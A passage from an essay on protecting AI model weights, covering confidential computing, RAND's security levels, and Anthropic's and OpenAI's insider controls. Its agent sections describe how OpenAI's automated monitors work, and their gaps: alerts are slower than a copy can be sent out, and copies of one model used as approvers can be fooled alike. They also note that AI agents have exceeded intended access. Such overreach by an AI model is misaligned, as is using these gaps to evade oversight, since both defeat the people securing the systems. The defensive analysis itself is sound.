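1. The processor starts a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
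2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and it and the virtual machine agree on keys for the traffic between them.
3. Both the processor and the GPU produce *attestation* reports, signed statements of what hardware and software they are running.
4. An outside key service checks the reports and releases the key to the weights only if they match an approved configuration.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

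The third step matters because the host's administrator assigns the GPU and could assign the wrong one. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a design in which the virtual machine must obtain an attestation token from the GPU to confirm that the GPU has the expected configuration. If all five steps work, Petrov can restart the host, detach the GPU or shut everything down, but he sees only encrypted data.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both, but in September 2025 no cloud provider offered its B100 chips in confidential mode.

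By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Running a model in this mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40% with some standard software. Confidential mode slowed training on all eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and assumed without testing that the protection works. They used a single server, so their figures leave out traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on.

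Confidential mode makes Petrov's repair harder. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and some timing functions in this mode because they could leak the contents of memory. An operator trying to find out why a GPU is slow therefore loses some of his best diagnostic tools. He can restart the node in ordinary mode and reproduce the fault with a harmless test model, provided that the key service does not release the real weights to a node in that state.

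Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack named TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and used the data it captured to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems. Some were attestation keys, which an attacker could also use to defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without it. The device used cheap off-the-shelf electronics, according to SC Media, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

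The attack could defeat the key service as well as the encryption, because a service that trusts a forged report may send the key to an unprotected machine. *PAL*M* excludes this kind of attack from its threat model, which is reasonable for a tenant in a well-guarded data center. But the technicians who replace faulty memory modules work where an attacker has to be. A site could let an operator like Petrov log in remotely and give the physical work to somebody else, so that a theft by this method would probably need both of them.

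The design is also hard for outsiders to check. Most of the relevant software is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's system from patents, public talks and experiments on an H100. They reported security problems to NVIDIA. Buyers of these GPUs largely have to trust the manufacturer, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators could study a vendor's source code before they rated its product.

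Even working perfectly, the hardware protects the virtual machine from the host but not from people allowed inside it. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. If a site runs a whole Kubernetes node inside one virtual machine, the cloud provider can't read the weights, but an operator with root on that node can. To exclude the operator too, the site has to put the model in a separate virtual machine and remove administrators' ability to run commands in pods.

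The platform engineers build the image that runs inside the attested environment. A doctored image could copy the weights to an outside address and still produce a genuine attestation report. The key service would reject it only if it weren't on the list of approved images, so whoever edits that list has much of the System Programmer's power. A two-person rule suits these edits because nobody has to make them during a repair. But each software update adds an entry, and a reviewer who approves several a week may stop reading them.

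## 2024 to 2026: administrator access at AI developers

AI developers could already adopt most of the controls in the last section, but outsiders can rarely tell which they have adopted. A company may commit to a control, claim it is in place, or let outside experts test it. These three kinds of evidence deserve different weight, because a company can drop a commitment and can be mistaken about its own practice.

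### RAND's five security levels

People often describe how well an AI developer protects its model weights using a scale from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of leading AI companies, and listed minimum measures for each level as a rough guide, not a compliance standard. RAND doesn't inspect companies or award levels, whereas the National Computer Security Center evaluated systems before rating them B2 or B3.

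| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main rules for insiders and privileged staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few predefined roles with least privilege; no shared accounts; a log of which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Insiders outside the threat model; a log of sensitive actions that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Limits on how many people have access; no permanent access; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; extensive screening every six months |
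| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Logs that hardware protects from editing; a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that gives access to the weights; no physical access for one or two people without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody interacts with the system alone; no way to recover a lost key; security before keeping the system running |

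RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. A company at SL2 can give its full development team access to sensitive assets. In this respect SL2 resembles the Orange Book's B1, which placed real restrictions on ordinary users but few on administrators.

At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection with limited output, up to 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must also approve each copy. At the betrayal rate assumed earlier, one per 1,000 people a year, the chance of at least one traitor in a year is about 9.5% among 100 people, 4.9% among 50 and 2.0% among 20. Among 500 people it would be about 39%.

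The limited connection is meant to make theft slow. As an example, RAND suggests letting each researcher take out one gigabyte a month. An operator could copy the 114-gigabyte model in the last section in a minute and a half over a fast connection. Under RAND's quota, one researcher would need nine and a half years to take it out, and fifty researchers working together would need a little over two months. RAND also suggests keeping the total output below 1% of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year, which is less than a single researcher's quota of 12.

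These limits restrict researchers who use the approved connection, but Petrov, the on-call operator, could bypass that connection if he had root on a live node. At SL3, RAND therefore rules out direct read access to the weights even for authorized users, except in the isolated network. SL4 limits every connection, for example by using cables with limited capacity. At RAND's suggested ceiling of 5% of the model a year, Petrov would need 20 years to send out the whole model.

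RAND also addressed some weaknesses of a two-person rule. SL3 requires that nobody be able to skip the second approval, for instance by editing a file directly or forcing a change through with a command. The 24-hour wait at SL4 guards against an attacker who controls several employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. It gives other employees a day to see the change and block it.

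RAND's lists focus more on restricting access than on dividing administrators' jobs. The closest equivalent to the 1989 guide's Auditor is the SL4 log, which can be sent over one-way links to a separate network. A company could still lose much of the benefit by letting one engineer administer both the servers and the log network.

### Two extensions in 2026

Besides weights, developers want to protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to these techniques. A person may be able to explain such a technique in one conversation, so limits on network output do little to protect it. The main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. Formal insider-threat programs begin at the third level, as they do for weights.

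A company can be at different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Separating administrator roles does more to protect the weights than the techniques. Linwei Ding, for example, took documents from Google using only an engineer's read access.

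The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's highest security level, SL5, into 43 controls based on the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalog. The goal is for developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The first version, published in March 2026 and updated in June, concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead. The standard is a target for future construction, not evidence of what any developer does now. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

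### Anthropic and the insiders outside its scope

Anthropic has its own scale, AI Safety Levels, which requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 treated insiders differently.

In May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The previous version had excluded only sophisticated insiders who were also compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic still promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk.

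The standard defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider had persistent access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. A basic insider had no such access. The standard therefore covered a salesperson who tried to break into the cluster, but not an unskilled operator with root on a node. It largely excluded attacks by the employees whose jobs were closest to the old Secure Operator and System Programmer roles.

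The controls Anthropic claimed to have went further than that promise. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 of them, including two-party authorization for access to model weights, stricter procedures for changing systems, and software that lets employees' computers run only approved programs. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, although it called these limits preliminary. It aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, but two-party authorization and the data transfer limits would also hinder a dishonest administrator.

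Because of the exclusion, a theft by one of Anthropic's administrators would not have shown that the company had failed to meet the standard in its 2025 policy. The exclusion doesn't show that Anthropic left its administrators unchecked. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 wording may not describe its current rules.

Two-party authorization also doesn't specify how to divide roles. It requires a second person, but it doesn't require that person to have a different job or someone else to keep the log. Two platform engineers who approve each other's requests would satisfy it, like the two System Programmers in Gligor's two-person login.

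### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft Azure. The company built a service called AccessManager to control who can use which resources.

Suppose Ortiz, the researcher in the earlier examples, asks to open the storage that holds a model's weights. AccessManager sends her request to approvers designated by policy. More than one must agree, and her access expires after a set period unless she renews it. Hale couldn't give her this access alone, although he could raise her clearance by himself on an XTS-400.

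He might get around the rule if he could change AccessManager's policy or code. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve infrastructure code before deployment, which is a useful check on its platform engineers. It did not disclose whether AccessManager's policies go through the same process. It also said that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but it did not say who may grant them.

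Divided administration depends on whether different people operate the machines, grant the permissions and keep the logs. OpenAI did not disclose this in 2024 or in the stricter security requirements it published in August 2026. It deliberately withheld details of how it detects intruders, and RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that one person holds all three jobs. Still, disclosing that log custodians have no access to weights would probably not help a thief much.

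OpenAI's 2024 account says that an outside security consultancy had tried to break into the research environment and that OpenAI used internal and external teams to simulate attackers. OpenAI didn't name the consultancy or disclose its findings. It also didn't disclose whether any testers started with an administrator's account, the most important test here. RAND's SL3 calls for testers to receive employee credentials. Without them, a test resembles the Orange Book's penetration tests, in which testers had only the powers of ordinary users.

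OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reduced standing privileges (access that people or programs keep when they don't need it) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company also required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and was improving its collection of security logs. These are OpenAI's claims about its own practice, and some of the work was still under way. They imply that some standing privileges remained two years after OpenAI described expiring access, perhaps because the expiry rule covered only sensitive resources.

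According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026), five insiders, including former employees, said that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

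Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* adds OpenAI's statement that the shared code repository does not contain the weights and that the company keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. If that is right, the complaint is more about the kind of information that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote about than about administrator access to models.

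Researchers also reportedly changed some internal testing tools often, without a rigorous security check of each change, a complaint closer to the old System Programmer problem. This could be true even with OpenAI's two-approval rule. The tools may not have counted as infrastructure, and a colleague who approves a change may be checking only that it works. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how far their complaints describe the company's systems in late 2026.

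In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers saw a need for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls are relevant to another allegation in the case, about an AI tool, though they would not prevent someone from hiding a recording device.

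### AI agents as operators and auditors

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. It isn't clear whether he could have opened the same documents himself. If the tool could read more than he could, he would have gained its access by using it, much as Petrov could gain a backup program's powers by starting a pod under its account.

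An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task by using other software, needs some kind of login. If it uses an employee's account, reviewers can't tell from the log which actions were the agent's and which were the employee's, the same problem that arises when administrators share a password. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for giving every agent its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Separate identities would meet the Orange Book's C2 requirement for individual accountability, but they alone would not meet the B2 requirement to separate operators from administrators.

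Agents have taken on parts of several administrative roles at OpenAI:

- In 2024, a GPT-4 model inside AccessManager suggested which role a researcher should request. This was a small part of the Security Administrator's job, and a person still approved the request.
- By August 2026, automated investigators were examining other models' actions for signs of data theft or unauthorized access, which is Auditor's work.
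- The company was also using models to test the boundaries of its research environment, and it expected models to do most of its security work soon.

The 2024 arrangement carried little risk because the model could only advise. It may even have improved the division of power, since OpenAI meant it to steer people toward narrow roles rather than broad ones that also included the access they needed.

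The automated investigators have a larger role. In OpenAI's description, simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

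Sending the alert to three teams improves on B3, where the alarm went to the security administrator even if he was the one breaking the rules. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity, and a copy of a model can be sent out in less than two minutes, so this monitoring would have to be combined with limits on the network. Because the detectors examine tokens produced by models, they also can't detect a human administrator who copies the weights with ordinary commands.

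AI agents have sometimes exceeded the access their developers intended, so the permissions of an agent that operates a cluster matter as much as a human operator's. These permissions also matter because of the number of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The figure doesn't show how many of them can restart jobs, change permissions or read model weights, and most may do nothing more sensitive than write code.

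A two-person rule meant for people is hard to apply to so many agents. If 30,000 agents each needed one human approval a day, and each approval took a minute, reviewers would spend 500 hours a day on approvals, which is a full day's work for about 63 people. If only one agent in a hundred needed approval, the work would take five hours a day. The rule is practical only if most agents have no access to anything sensitive.

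A company might instead let a second agent approve the first agent's request. This would be fast, but two copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a document that deceives one may deceive the other. Most of the benefit depends on the two parties being independent, as with the four programmers in the earlier example. A different model, or a simple program that checks a fixed rule, would probably be a better approver than a copy.

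RAND's limits on access could also cover agents if a company applied them to accounts. Its suggested output quota applies to at most 50 "accounts or identities", which would exclude almost all of 30,000 agents. If every agent had the one-gigabyte monthly quota, together they could take out 30 terabytes a month, enough for many copies of a model.

Companies first have to know what their agents are doing. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US defense agency bulletin reporting that 44% of surveyed organizations had little or no visibility into AI agents' activity. The figure isn't specific to AI developers, which have more reason and more skill than most organizations to monitor their agents.

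### The dispute over cost

People disagree about how much research a company should give up to prevent a single administrator from having complete power over a valuable model, but few argue that one person should have that power.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to safer environments. It estimated that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. At that rate, a cluster with 1,000 GPUs running inference would need about 200 more for monitoring. Most of this burden comes from containing AI models rather than dividing administrators' powers, so it is only a rough guide to the burden of separating roles.

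Competition makes AI developers reluctant to accept delays. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as NDTV reports. Some employees who had raised security concerns got a similar impression of management. However, one person said that OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, and the company paused some training that summer. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to make sacrifices for security after its own models became a threat to its systems, but it is less clear whether it would do as much to guard against its employees.

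The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. They disputed how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered cheap and very useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND argued that better-designed connections to the weights could ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run an experiment without being able to copy the model doesn't need to be one of the few people trusted with the weights.

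Dividing administrators' powers is harder when repairs are urgent. Suppose Petrov has to wait half an hour for a second person to approve each login to a faulty node. With 300 repairs a year, as in the earlier example, eight GPUs per node and an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the delays cost about $3,000 a year. If each fault stalls a training job on 10,000 GPUs, they cost about $3.75 million a year.

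The true figure depends mostly on whether the job can continue without the faulty node. If the cluster has spare nodes and the job can restart from a recently saved copy, Petrov can wait for his approver while training continues. A company could therefore buy spare machines as part of the cost of dividing administrators' powers. It would also need people on call at night who know enough to judge Petrov's request, and they may cost more than the idle GPUs.

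At SL5, RAND does not allow a company to break the rules even to restore a failed system. If engineers could fix an urgent fault only by connecting an outside device to the isolated network, they would have to leave the system down. They also could not recover a lost key or the data it protected. A company that sells access to its models would find these rules hard to accept, but they prevent a dishonest administrator from using the most likely excuse, an emergency.

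Spare machines don't help researchers whose work requires the weights. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) gives users full access to the weights and so fails the SL3 rules. Researchers could still run it in the isolated network, but they would have to work in a room where they could not bring in or take out storage devices.
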